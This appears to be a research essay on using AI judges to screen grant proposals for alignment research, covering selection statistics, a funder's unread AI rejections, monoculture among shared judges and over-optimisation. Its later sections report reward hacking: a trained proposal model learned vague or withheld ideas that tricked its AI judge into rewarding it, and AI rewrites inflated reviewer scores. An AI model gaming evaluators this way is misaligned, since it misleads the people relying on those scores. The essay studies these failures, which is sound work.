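A correlation of 0.26 sounds poor, and how much use it is depends on what the funder does with the scores. Suppose that a project's true value and the judge's score both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. If the funder picks the proposal with the highest score out of n, then on average it gains

r × m(n)

compared with picking at random. Here m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, and the gain is in standard deviations of value. For 10 proposals m is about 1.5, for 100 it is 2.5, and for 1,000 it is 3.2.

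With 100 proposals, a perfect judge gains 2.5 standard deviations over a random choice, and a judge with a correlation of 0.26 gains 0.65, about a quarter as much. The weaker judge's top pick has about a one in four chance of truly being in the best tenth, compared with one in ten for a random choice.

The formula also implies that generating more proposals does little to make up for a weak judge. Going from 100 to 1,000 proposals raises the weak judge's gain only from 0.65 to 0.84. With 100 proposals, doubling the judge's correlation would raise the gain to 1.3, which the weak judge would need well over a million proposals to match. AI systems that can write many proposals are therefore of limited use to a funder whose judge is weak.

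Screening demands less of the judge. The table shows how many of the truly best tenth of proposals a funder would lose by rejecting the lowest-scoring ones. The 0.45 row roughly matches how well the formula in the innovation contests tracked the experts' choices.

| Judge's correlation with true value | Gain from its top choice among 100 | Best tenth lost if it rejects 10% | Best tenth lost if it rejects 20% | Best tenth lost if it rejects 50% |
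|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.17 | 0.43 | 5% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 4% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.45 | 1.13 | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 1 (perfect) | 2.51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.26, a funder can reject a fifth of its proposals and lose about one in eleven of the best. If it rejects half, it loses almost a third of the best.

Losing a third of the best proposals may not matter much if a panel chooses among the rest. Suppose a funder can support 10 of 100 proposals and its panel's scores correlate at 0.6 with true value. If the panel reads all 100, the ten winners will on average be 1.04 standard deviations better than a random ten. If the AI first rejects half and the panel reads the other 50, the figure is 1.00. It would fall to 0.82 if half were rejected at random instead, and to 0.45 if the AI chose all ten winners.

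Sifting with a weak AI judge can halve the panel's reading while barely lowering the average quality of funded proposals. The panel would have missed some of the good proposals the judge rejects anyway, and plenty of good ones remain. If the panel is also weak, with a correlation of only 0.3, sifting first slightly raises the average, from 0.52 to 0.60, because the AI adds information the panel lacks.

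The calculations above treat 0.26 as the AI's correlation with true value, but the UK study measured its correlation with reviewers. If the reviewers' average has a correlation of 0.5 with value, and the AI has only learned to imitate what reviewers like, the AI's correlation with value is 0.26 × 0.5, or 0.13. If instead the AI and the reviewers agree only because both can partly detect which projects are valuable, it is 0.26 / 0.5, or 0.52. The top choice among 100 gains 0.33 standard deviations in the first case and 1.3 in the second, and the study's data fit both. The AI's correlation with value could even be below 0.13 if it agrees with reviewers mainly about polished writing.

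Among well-scored NIH grants, reviewers' percentile scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity (a correlation of roughly 0.1). An AI that learned only to imitate such scores would be almost useless for finding the most productive projects among good applications, though it might still recognise bad ones.

### What went wrong at CRANE

CRANE's call for cybersecurity projects shows how a funder can get into trouble even when it has warned applicants that it might use AI. The call, published in June (CRANE, 2026), offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. It said that CRANE might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

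Applicants could reasonably have taken this to mean that a person would at least look at every proposal. As Times Higher Education reported, nobody looked at the half that the AI rejected, so no reviewer was accountable for those decisions. CRANE had invited proposals on several topics, including how to avoid excessive trust in automated decisions and keep meaningful human control.

A weak judge starts to lose many of the best proposals when it cuts the pool by half. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than the models in the UK study, but if its correlation with true value was 0.26, it would have rejected about a third of the best tenth of proposals. The call had welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals", which an AI that prefers familiar ideas would be especially likely to reject.

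CRANE promised a second review, Times Higher Education reported. If the reviewers do not know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE could count how many of those they would now fund. This would directly measure the good proposals the sift would have missed, which is evidence that research on AI judges badly needs. The number would be small and would reflect the reviewers' opinions, but other funders could collect the same figure at little expense.

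The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses language models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people then check those applications quickly before rejecting them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) discusses the foundation's pilot and the ethics of the method. A quick check takes far less time than a full review and gives an unusual proposal a second chance. However, a hurried checker who already knows the AI's verdict may simply agree with it, a weakness that also appeared at MIT Solve.

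### Faster decisions without AI judges

UKRI wants to at least halve its grant processing time by 2031. Only one of the eight measures it announced in September 2026 involves AI assessment, a trial on past applications. The trial cannot harm any applicant, but it can only measure agreement with past decisions, not whether the rejected applications would have led to good research.

Another measure is a trial in which UKRI's own staff may reject some applications before expert review. Staff may know less about the subject than a language model does, so they may not sift more accurately. But applicants would have a person to hold responsible, which matters to funders that share the ERC's view of judgement as a human duty. Running the AI on the same applications, without acting on its verdicts, would show whether the AI or the staff reject more proposals that experts would have funded.

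UKRI also plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reports that a pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65%. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, which addresses the shortage of reviewers. The risk is that applicants have a reason to mark down their competitors.

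UKRI will limit the number of applications for some calls. Salmon points out that limits on each university shift selection to the universities, which may be less experienced at it. A university with 30 drafts and three places might then use its own AI judge, and the funder would have no way to check how well it worked.

### Why rare ideas change the calculation

The calculations so far used a bell curve for project value, in which the best project is only a few standard deviations above average. The value of research projects may be more uneven. If one project in a thousand is worth more than the rest combined, the average value of the funded projects depends mainly on whether they include it.

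Rank correlation is a poor measure of whether a judge will keep an exceptional proposal. A judge could put 99 ordinary proposals in exactly the right order but place the one exceptional proposal last. Its rank correlation with the correct order would be 0.94, far higher than any AI judge has achieved on grants. But a funder that used this judge to remove only the bottom 1% would reject the exceptional proposal.

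The filter from the innovation contests could make a similar mistake, because it removes atypical ideas by design. All five winners of the consumer goods contest survived it, but the company's own experts chose those winners, and experts also tend to be wary of very unusual ideas. This wariness limits the harm an AI sift can do, because rejecting an exceptional proposal early matters only if the panel would have recognised it.

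A rough calculation shows how cheap reading is by comparison. A person should read a proposal if

chance that it is exceptional × chance that the panel would then fund it × extra value if funded > cost of reading it.

Ding and colleagues estimated that a review costs $54.90, so four reviews cost about $220. Suppose that an exceptional project is worth $10 million more than an ordinary one, and that the panel would fund half of the exceptional projects it read. Paying for four reviews of a proposal is then worthwhile if the chance that it is exceptional is more than about 1 in 23,000. No existing test could show that the proposals an AI rejects have a lower chance than that.

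This argument does not mean that funders should read everything carefully, because the same formula would justify reading thousands of nearly hopeless proposals, and experienced reviewers have limited time. If they rush through 800 applications, they may overlook an exceptional one that they would have noticed among 400. The case for sifting is strongest when reviewers are already overloaded, and weakest when a funder only wants to save the cost of a few more reviews.

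### How far this applies to alignment research

Open calls for alignment research are somewhat like innovation contests, because anyone may apply and some applications will be off-topic, incomplete or incoherent. A language model should be able to recognise most of these, as it did when researchers deliberately broke sound machine-learning plans. The contest evidence is of little use for the pitches that mentors write for Anthropic's fellows, because experienced researchers have already removed the easy rejections. It is also of little use for AI-written proposals, which are usually complete and fluent whatever the quality of the idea, so the weak ones are harder to spot.

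It is also unclear which row of the table describes an AI judge of alignment proposals. For scores that follow a bell curve, a judge that picks the better of two random proposals with probability a has a correlation of

r = sin(π(a − ½)).

Fable 5's 60% on TASTE corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. But the margin of error on that score ran from 50% to 70%, which corresponds to correlations from 0 to about 0.59. At the bottom of that range, an AI sift is no better than choosing at random, and at the top it would be better than the filter in the innovation contests. The pairs in TASTE were also further apart in quality than random pairs would be, which raises the judge's score, while errors in the labels lower it.

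The number of good applications a weak judge loses also depends on how many it rejects. AISI's assessors cut more than 800 applications to 101, rejecting about 87%. A judge with a correlation of 0.26 that made the same cut would lose about three quarters of the best tenth of applications. AISI's assessors had information about the teams as well as the ideas, and nobody knows how many good applications they lost. But an AI judge as weak as the ones tested on UK grants could take over only a small part of that work, such as removing the 10% or 20% of applications it ranks lowest.

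Missing a good idea does less harm to a company running a contest than to a funder of alignment research. An airline that overlooks one idea for a new service will probably hear a similar one next year. In alignment research, the most important proposal may address a failure that few people have thought of, and it may use unfamiliar terms because the field has not yet settled on any. An AI that judges proposals by their resemblance to earlier work would rank such a proposal near the bottom.

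A funder can estimate how often its AI sift rejects fundable proposals by having people review a random sample of the rejections, mixed with other proposals so that the reviewers do not know the AI's verdict. If they find nothing worth funding among 60 rejections, the rate is probably below 5%. If the AI rejected 400 proposals in total, up to 20 of them could still be worth funding. Lowering the limit to 1% would require reviewing about 300 rejections and finding none worth funding, so people would have to read most of the 400.

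Sampling will almost never catch a lone exceptional proposal, so a funder worried about missing one needs another way to find it. In Hyve's contests, an expert who particularly liked a low-rated idea could add it to the shortlist if the other experts did not object, and the jury could consider any idea in the contest. Alignment funders could let each reviewer browse the titles and summaries of rejected proposals and bring one back for a full review.

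## How a shared judge could narrow the field

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar judges and so make the same mistakes. If one funder rejects an unusual proposal, the others are then likely to reject it too.

Suppose each of ten funders has an 80% chance of rejecting an unusual but good proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they all follow one AI judge with the same rejection rate, that chance rises to 80%. No funder could notice the change from its own records, because each still rejects such proposals as often as before. To give these proposals the same chance of funding as ten independent funders would, the shared judge would have to reject only about 11% of them.

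Independent funders also fund more bad proposals. If each rejects a worthless proposal 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will fund it. A wasted grant usually matters less than a lost line of research, but which does more harm overall depends on how many worthless proposals arrive for each good one.

### How a more accurate judge can lower overall quality

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing a judge can do harm even when the judge is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

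The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who comes first, each ranking's top candidate must still be better, on average, than its second candidate. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms relied on people.

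Kleinberg and Raghavan explain the result with a committee that has just hired its first choice. It can now hire the runner-up, or rank the remaining candidates again the next day. Under the first condition it should rank them again, because the top candidate in the new ranking is worth more than the runner-up in the first. Two firms that share a ranking give up that benefit.

The same thing can happen with research grants. Suppose two funders can each back one project, and one project in the pool is exceptional. Each funder's own panel ranks it first 50% of the time. The shared AI ranks it first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. A coin toss decides who chooses first, and independent judges that miss the exceptional project almost never pick the same ordinary one. The table gives one funder's chance of backing the exceptional project.

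| This funder's judge | Other funder uses its own panel | Other funder uses the shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 37.5% | 35% |
| The shared AI | 45% | 36% |

Each funder does better with the AI, whatever the other does. But if both switch from panels to the AI, each funder's chance falls from 37.5% to 36%, and the chance that at least one backs the project falls from 75% to 72%. That second chance is highest, at 80%, when one funder uses a panel and the other uses the AI.

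The harm disappears if the AI is much better than the panels. If it ranked the exceptional project first 70% of the time and second 12% of the time, two funders sharing it would find the project 82% of the time, more often than two panels would. One panel and one AI would still do best, at 85%. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows only that some algorithms cause the problem, in a market where two firms each make one hire. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total value that one kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the losses could be in other models.

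### How alike different models' mistakes are

Funders could each choose a different model, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so by chance they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

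Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is nearly right, capable judges will tend to choose it even if they have nothing else in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using AI ratings of real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had picked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. When each firm used a model drawn at random from a varied set, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been weak enough that every firm was right to reject them.

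The simulation also shows that accuracy matters as well as variety. Among the markets that used AI, firms made the worst hires when they all shared one randomly chosen model, and the best when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models' mistakes were more alike than a random mix's, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Similar mistakes can also bias a judge towards particular authors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A funder therefore can't guarantee impartial verdicts on AI-written proposals just by using a judge from a different company than the model that wrote them. The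 researchers also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges on a text-classification test, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

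By the same formula, ten funders using ten such models would also be equivalent to about 2.2 independent funders. As a rough guide, the chance that they all reject the unusual proposal would then be 0.8^2.2, or about 61%. That is better than the 80% for a single shared judge, but still much closer to that figure than to the 11% for independent funders.

All these tests had right answers, which research proposals often lack. *LitReview Arena* (2026) is closer to the task of judging proposals, because its judges assessed literature reviews. Two AI models from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly. Inconsistency among experts does not explain the poor match well, since experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on how useful a review was overall. *LitReview Arena* suggests that the models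 share a preference for fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether a proposed research direction is insightful.

### What AI judges overlook in safety proposals

TASTE gives some idea of what a shared judge might miss. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. They compared each model's answers with its own overall choices and with the researchers' choices.

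| Quality, as the model rated it | Correlation with the model's own choices | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, but their importance ratings did little to predict the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings predicted those choices much better, yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. The rubric had told both people and models to mark down ideas that a well-known paper already covered. Both groups tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as less tractable, so the models were not simply favoring easier projects.

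If many funders relied on such judges, money could flow towards problems that already look important and away from new ones. A simple remedy would be to ask the model about novelty separately and add its answer to the verdict. But one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the preference for novelty may be partly that person's, and reviewers in the medical grant competition gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

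The range of proposals in TASTE may also explain the difference, because the selection process had already removed many of the least familiar ones. For each question, an AI model compared 20 candidate proposals with the 93 human pitches and rated the similarity of each pair from 1 (a different area of AI safety) to 5 (the same proposal). Each candidate's highest rating was used as an estimate of its quality. The final selection balanced this estimate against variety.

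Baig and colleagues judged that selecting for similarity made the proposals better but less novel compared with the human work. That was a reasonable tradeoff for a test that needed plausible proposals. A funder using the same filter would favour proposals that resembled last year's successes. If it then added the winners to the comparison set, and applicants studied them too, proposals could converge on the same few ideas over successive rounds.

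### Whether AI narrows research elsewhere

There is more evidence about the ideas AI systems generate than about the ideas they select. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the earlier work it built on and asked for a new idea. Of the human ideas in the published papers, 12.1% were attempts to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. People more often changed one part of an existing method. In a comparison involving two models, replacing a component was the main step in 9% of human ideas and 1% of AI ideas.

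The two models' ideas for the same paper were also more similar to each other than either was to the human idea. Letting the models reason for longer narrowed their ideas further, raising Qwen3-8B's share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 52% to 59%. One model unsurprisingly has a narrower range than thousands of researchers, but that comparison is the relevant one if thousands of researchers start using the same model.

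A narrower range of ideas would do no harm if it left out only bad ones, but the evidence on this differs for AI and human ideas. In the blind reviews for *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that did. Human papers that resembled no AI proposal scored 72, slightly above the 69 for those that did. Similarly, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that human ideas in areas that 66 models rarely cover did not appear to be the weak ones. A judge that penalises unfamiliar ideas may therefore be right about many AI proposals but wrong about human ones.

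Giving each AI agent a different topic restored much of the variety. *IdeaTaste* measured how much of each idea had no close match in the same collection. For ideas about machine learning systems, the figure was 85% among human papers and 49% among proposals by the model K2 Horizon. Assigning topics raised K2 Horizon's figure to 83%. A funder could similarly reserve money for each of several research directions and have the judge choose only within each one.

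Varied research directions also have to suit the people who will pursue them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) asked one model to suggest a research direction for each of 24 AI researchers. Some suggestions recurred even in this small group. According to the paper, simply making the suggestions more varied can produce directions that don't fit the researchers who receive them.

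*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) is the largest study of AI's effect on the breadth of science, covering 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Work that used AI moved towards the areas with the most data.

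This suggests that individual researchers can gain from a tool while their field narrows, but the parallel with AI judges is loose. Physics World reports that the papers came from six natural sciences and appeared between 1980 and 2025, so most predate capable language models. The study also concerns AI as a research tool, not as a judge. Alignment research could still narrow in the same way, by concentrating on failures that are already well measured.

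AI tools can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gave researchers structures for proteins that nobody had mapped. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have found no such shift in early drug development so far. An AI judge supplies no new data about a neglected problem, so it can't make the problem easier to study in the same way.

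### How varied human selection is now

The comparison with ten independent funders may overstate how independent current funding decisions are. A few people and organisations already have a large influence on alignment research. The pitches behind TASTE, for example, came from three organisations and went to one fellowship.

Counting funders can also give a false impression of variety, because one of them may supply most of the money. A common correction is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If one funder supplied 60% of the money and four others supplied 10% each, the field would have the equivalent of

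1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5

equal funders, not five. With three equal and independent funders, the unusual proposal would fail everywhere 51% of the time. Replacing them with one shared AI would raise that to 80%, which is a loss, but a much smaller one than the rise from 11%.

It is less clear that the people who choose safety research share the same tastes. The researchers in TASTE came from only two programmes, yet before discussion they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Even disagreement caused by careless reading gives a good proposal another chance, as a lottery would. If every funder used the same AI judge, they would lose that second chance as well as the careless reading.

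The effect of an AI judge also depends on whether it replaces people or joins them. If three human funders kept their own panels and a fourth funder using an AI with independent errors joined them, the chance that every funder rejected the unusual proposal would fall from 51% to 41%. An AI can widen the field if funders use it only to rescue rejected proposals, but it can narrow the field if they use it to reject proposals before anyone reads them.

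### Ways to vary the judges

Using several models is the simplest way to get different verdicts, but they need to differ in more than which company made them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five less accurate open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The most independent panel didn't always produce the most accurate majority vote, so a funder has to decide how much accuracy to give up for independence.

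How a funder combines the verdicts also matters. Suppose that three independent judges each have a 20% chance of approving the unusual proposal. If it needs two votes out of three, its chance of approval falls to about 10%. If each judge can spend a third of the budget alone, the chance that at least one approves it is 49%. Majority voting therefore reduces the variety that the funder gained by using several judges. Separate budgets preserve it, but they also fund more proposals that only one judge approves, by mistake.

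One model can also judge as several personas. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) gave a model personas based on earlier evidence, had them discuss interface designs and kept each persona's rating. The panel matched human ratings much more closely than a single judge did, and it showed where different groups of users disagreed. A funder could try personas such as an experimentalist who wants results this year and a theorist who worries about much more capable systems. But the personas would all draw on one model's knowledge, so they could share its blind spots. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's prompt and randomness settings did not make its output much more varied.

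A third option is to model individual experts instead of their average. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 AI-written product ideas. They gave AI judges up to nine past scores, either from the expert whose scores the judge had to predict or from other experts. They then measured what share of the ideas in the expert's top half the judge also put in its own top half. Random choice would give 50%.

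For technical validity, the overlap was 62% with the expert's own past scores and 46% with other people's. For market size, it was 67% and 49%. But for innovativeness, the judges did worse with the expert's own scores, at 56% against 68%. The experts agreed more about innovativeness than about most other qualities, which may be why other people's scores worked better there. Personal judges may therefore preserve differences of opinion about what will work, but do less to help a funder recognise new ideas.

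The same method had mixed results in TASTE, where models often turned a researcher's past verdicts into crude rules. One explanation described the researcher as a conservative scorer who usually gave 3s and marked down projects that used a lot of synthetic data. Ten judges built this way would disagree with one another, but some of that disagreement would come from oversimplifying how each expert judges. A funder should check that each judge predicts its own expert's new verdicts better than a general judge does.

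### How to measure narrowing

None of these studies measures whether selection by AI has narrowed safety research. An experiment could start with 200 proposals from a past alignment funding call, with the authors' names removed. Fifteen imaginary funders, in three groups of five, would each pick 40. In the first group, each funder would use a separate human panel. In the second, all five would use the same AI judge, and in the third, each would use a different model.

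The main result would be the number of proposals that no funder in a group picked. Five funders choosing at random would leave about 66 of the 200 unpicked, and five making identical choices would leave 160. Human panels would probably fall between these, because they should agree that some proposals are bad, so the useful comparison is between the AI groups and the human group. Researchers in TASTE spent six minutes per proposal. At that rate, five panels of three people would need about 300 hours of reading in total, which a large funder could pay for.

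The researchers would also need to know whether the AI judges had dropped good ideas. Other experts could rate the proposals that only human panels picked and those that only AI judges picked, without knowing who had picked each one. If the experts rated the human panels' picks just as highly, the AI judges would have dropped good ideas. If they rated those picks clearly lower, the AI judges would mostly have removed weak work. The experts could also sort all the proposals into research directions, to show whether the AI judges had dropped whole directions or only individual projects.

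A single round would miss any effect on what people propose next. To test this, AI agents could read the proposals that one group of funders had picked, then write 200 new ones for the same group to choose from. After several rounds, the researchers could compare how many research directions remained under each kind of judge. Agents would probably converge faster than people, so these rounds would show which kind of judge narrows a field more, but not how quickly it would happen in practice. To measure the speed, several funders could randomly assign part of each year's budget to AI selection and the rest to human panels, then track which research directions each part supported.

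## How selection by AI could distort safety research

An AI judge can distort research even if only one funder uses it, because applicants revise their drafts to score well and developers train models to write high-scoring proposals. If this goes far enough, it becomes over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising a proxy score lowers the quality it was meant to measure.

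### Choosing the best of many by a noisy score

The highest-scoring proposal usually looks better than it is, even when nobody tries to please the judge. Suppose each score is a proposal's true merit plus an error, and the errors have twice the standard deviation of merit. The winner probably has some merit, but it has also been lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best of n scores overstates merit on average:

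overstatement = (1 − h) × s × m(n).

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, h is the share of their variance that comes from merit, and m(n) is again the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 for merit and 2 for the errors, then s is √5 and h is 1/5. The highest-scoring of 16 proposals can be expected to score 3.95 above average, of which 0.79 is merit and 3.16 is error.

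| Proposals to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true merit | Winner's true merit if 1 proposal in 100 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 0.00 |

With random errors alone, a larger pool still produces a better winner. The last column assumes that one proposal in 100 has only average merit but exploits a flaw that puts it at the top of the ranking. A pool of four rarely contains such a proposal, while a pool of 1,000 almost always does, so enlarging the pool eventually makes the winner worse. If proposers learn about the flaw and one proposal in ten exploits it, the winner from a pool of 16 has a true merit of only 0.15.

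*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. One model's scores stood in for human opinion, and a second, imperfect model learned to predict them. As the researchers optimised harder for the second model's scores, the first model's scores rose and then fell. The researchers could see the fall only because they had defined the first model's scores as the true ones, which a funder of alignment research can't do.

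Reusing a small test has a similar effect. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An agent that keeps revising a proposal until one AI judge likes it is much like a model that keeps revising its instructions against very few questions.

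A judge can also do well on an ordinary test of agreement and still be bad at picking the best candidate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and its quality averages 0.74. The judge's overall correlation with quality could still be high if it does well on easier sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of work among five to eight than at comparing two. Some of that drop is inevitable because larger sets contain more wrong answers.

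### Writing for an AI reviewer

Training gives a model many chances to find a judge's flaws. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it whenever an AI judge decided that its idea matched the one in a real paper. The model learned to write very long or very vague ideas. It also learned to leave out the idea in a way that led the judge to supply one itself and then reward it.

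Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and eventually divided its work between three AI agents. They tested the versions on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. The share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% with the first version to 100% with the final one. Developers can therefore find and fix some flaws. However, the 100% is probably too high, because picking the best of many versions on the same examples is itself a best-of-n choice. This judge could also compare each idea with a real paper, which a funder assessing new proposals would not have.

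Tong and colleagues also trained an idea generator with an AI judge, and they used different AI models to assess its final ideas. That would expose a flaw that only the training judge had, but not one that all the models share.

Authors can raise their scores without training a model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 conference submissions without running new experiments, at a cost of about $0.25 per rewrite. AI reviewers then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a 1-to-10 scale. This increase is small, but it could decide which of several similar proposals gets funded.

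Baumann and colleagues found that most of the changes AI made to papers were stylistic, such as extra hedging and emphasis, and that the more substantial ones mostly added interpretations that the results did not support. This weakens the objection that the papers deserve higher scores because they are clearer, though Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can improve a paper's readability.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of these systems raised concerns about the papers' integrity but still gave them passing scores. Proposals may be easier to inflate than papers, because applicants can promise more than they can deliver without faking any results.

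The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington, whose AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. But they list manipulation among the worries about AI review, and good reviews of ordinary papers do not show that a reviewer can resist it. People can manipulate human reviewers too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one person may not work on another, whereas the same kind of rewrite raised scores from all three of the AI models they tested.

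Reviewers may adapt as well. Liu and colleagues model authors who either write for acceptance or pursue riskier research, and reviewers who either rely on quick signs of quality or check carefully. If y is the share of quick reviews and x is the share of authors writing for acceptance, then

authors' gain from writing for acceptance = α + βy,

reviewers' gain from reviewing quickly = γ + κx.

For example, if α is −0.2 and β is 0.5, writing for acceptance becomes the better strategy once more than 40% of reviews are quick. The resulting increase in submissions gives reviewers more work, which makes quick reviews more attractive. The opposite habits can also reinforce each other, so a temporary increase in careful checking could have a lasting effect if it led enough people to change their habits at once. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model shows how such a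 cycle could work but not how likely it is.

### The pull towards what people can measure

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test an interpretation with experiments but can't judge it by a single number. Conceptual research, such as working out which threats matter most, often can't be tested this way, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it.

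Automated research has begun with measurable problems. Chen and colleagues argue that the benchmarked failures their agents worked on are also comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can test a method against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. Their agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while their human researchers earned $150 an hour. Each team has good reasons to choose measurable problems, but the results that could train future judges then come mainly from those problems.

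Even an AI judge that reports its forecasts honestly could leave conceptual research with little funding. Suppose half of a funder's proposals are measurable and half are conceptual, with equally good work in both halves. The judge's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with true merit for measurable proposals and 0.2 for conceptual ones. Because the judge has less reliable evidence about the conceptual proposals, it is reasonable for it to forecast that nearly all of them will be close to average. If the funder backs the proposals with the top 10% of forecasts, conceptual work gets only about one grant in fifteen.

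Each of these decisions is defensible on its own, since the grant goes to a proposal with one of the best forecasts. Together they cause harm if researchers need the unfunded conceptual work to interpret their measurements, or if so little conceptual work gets funded that nobody learns to judge it. A judge that didn't adjust its scores for uncertainty could have the opposite bias, because its scores for conceptual proposals would vary more, putting more of them at the top.

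Little direct evidence shows how AI judges treat conceptual proposals. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o is an old model, and a novel proposal may still be easy to measure. The models in TASTE did not favour the proposals they rated as more tractable, which counts against a general preference for easy work. But TASTE contains only empirical proposals, so it can't show how judges compare them with conceptual ones.

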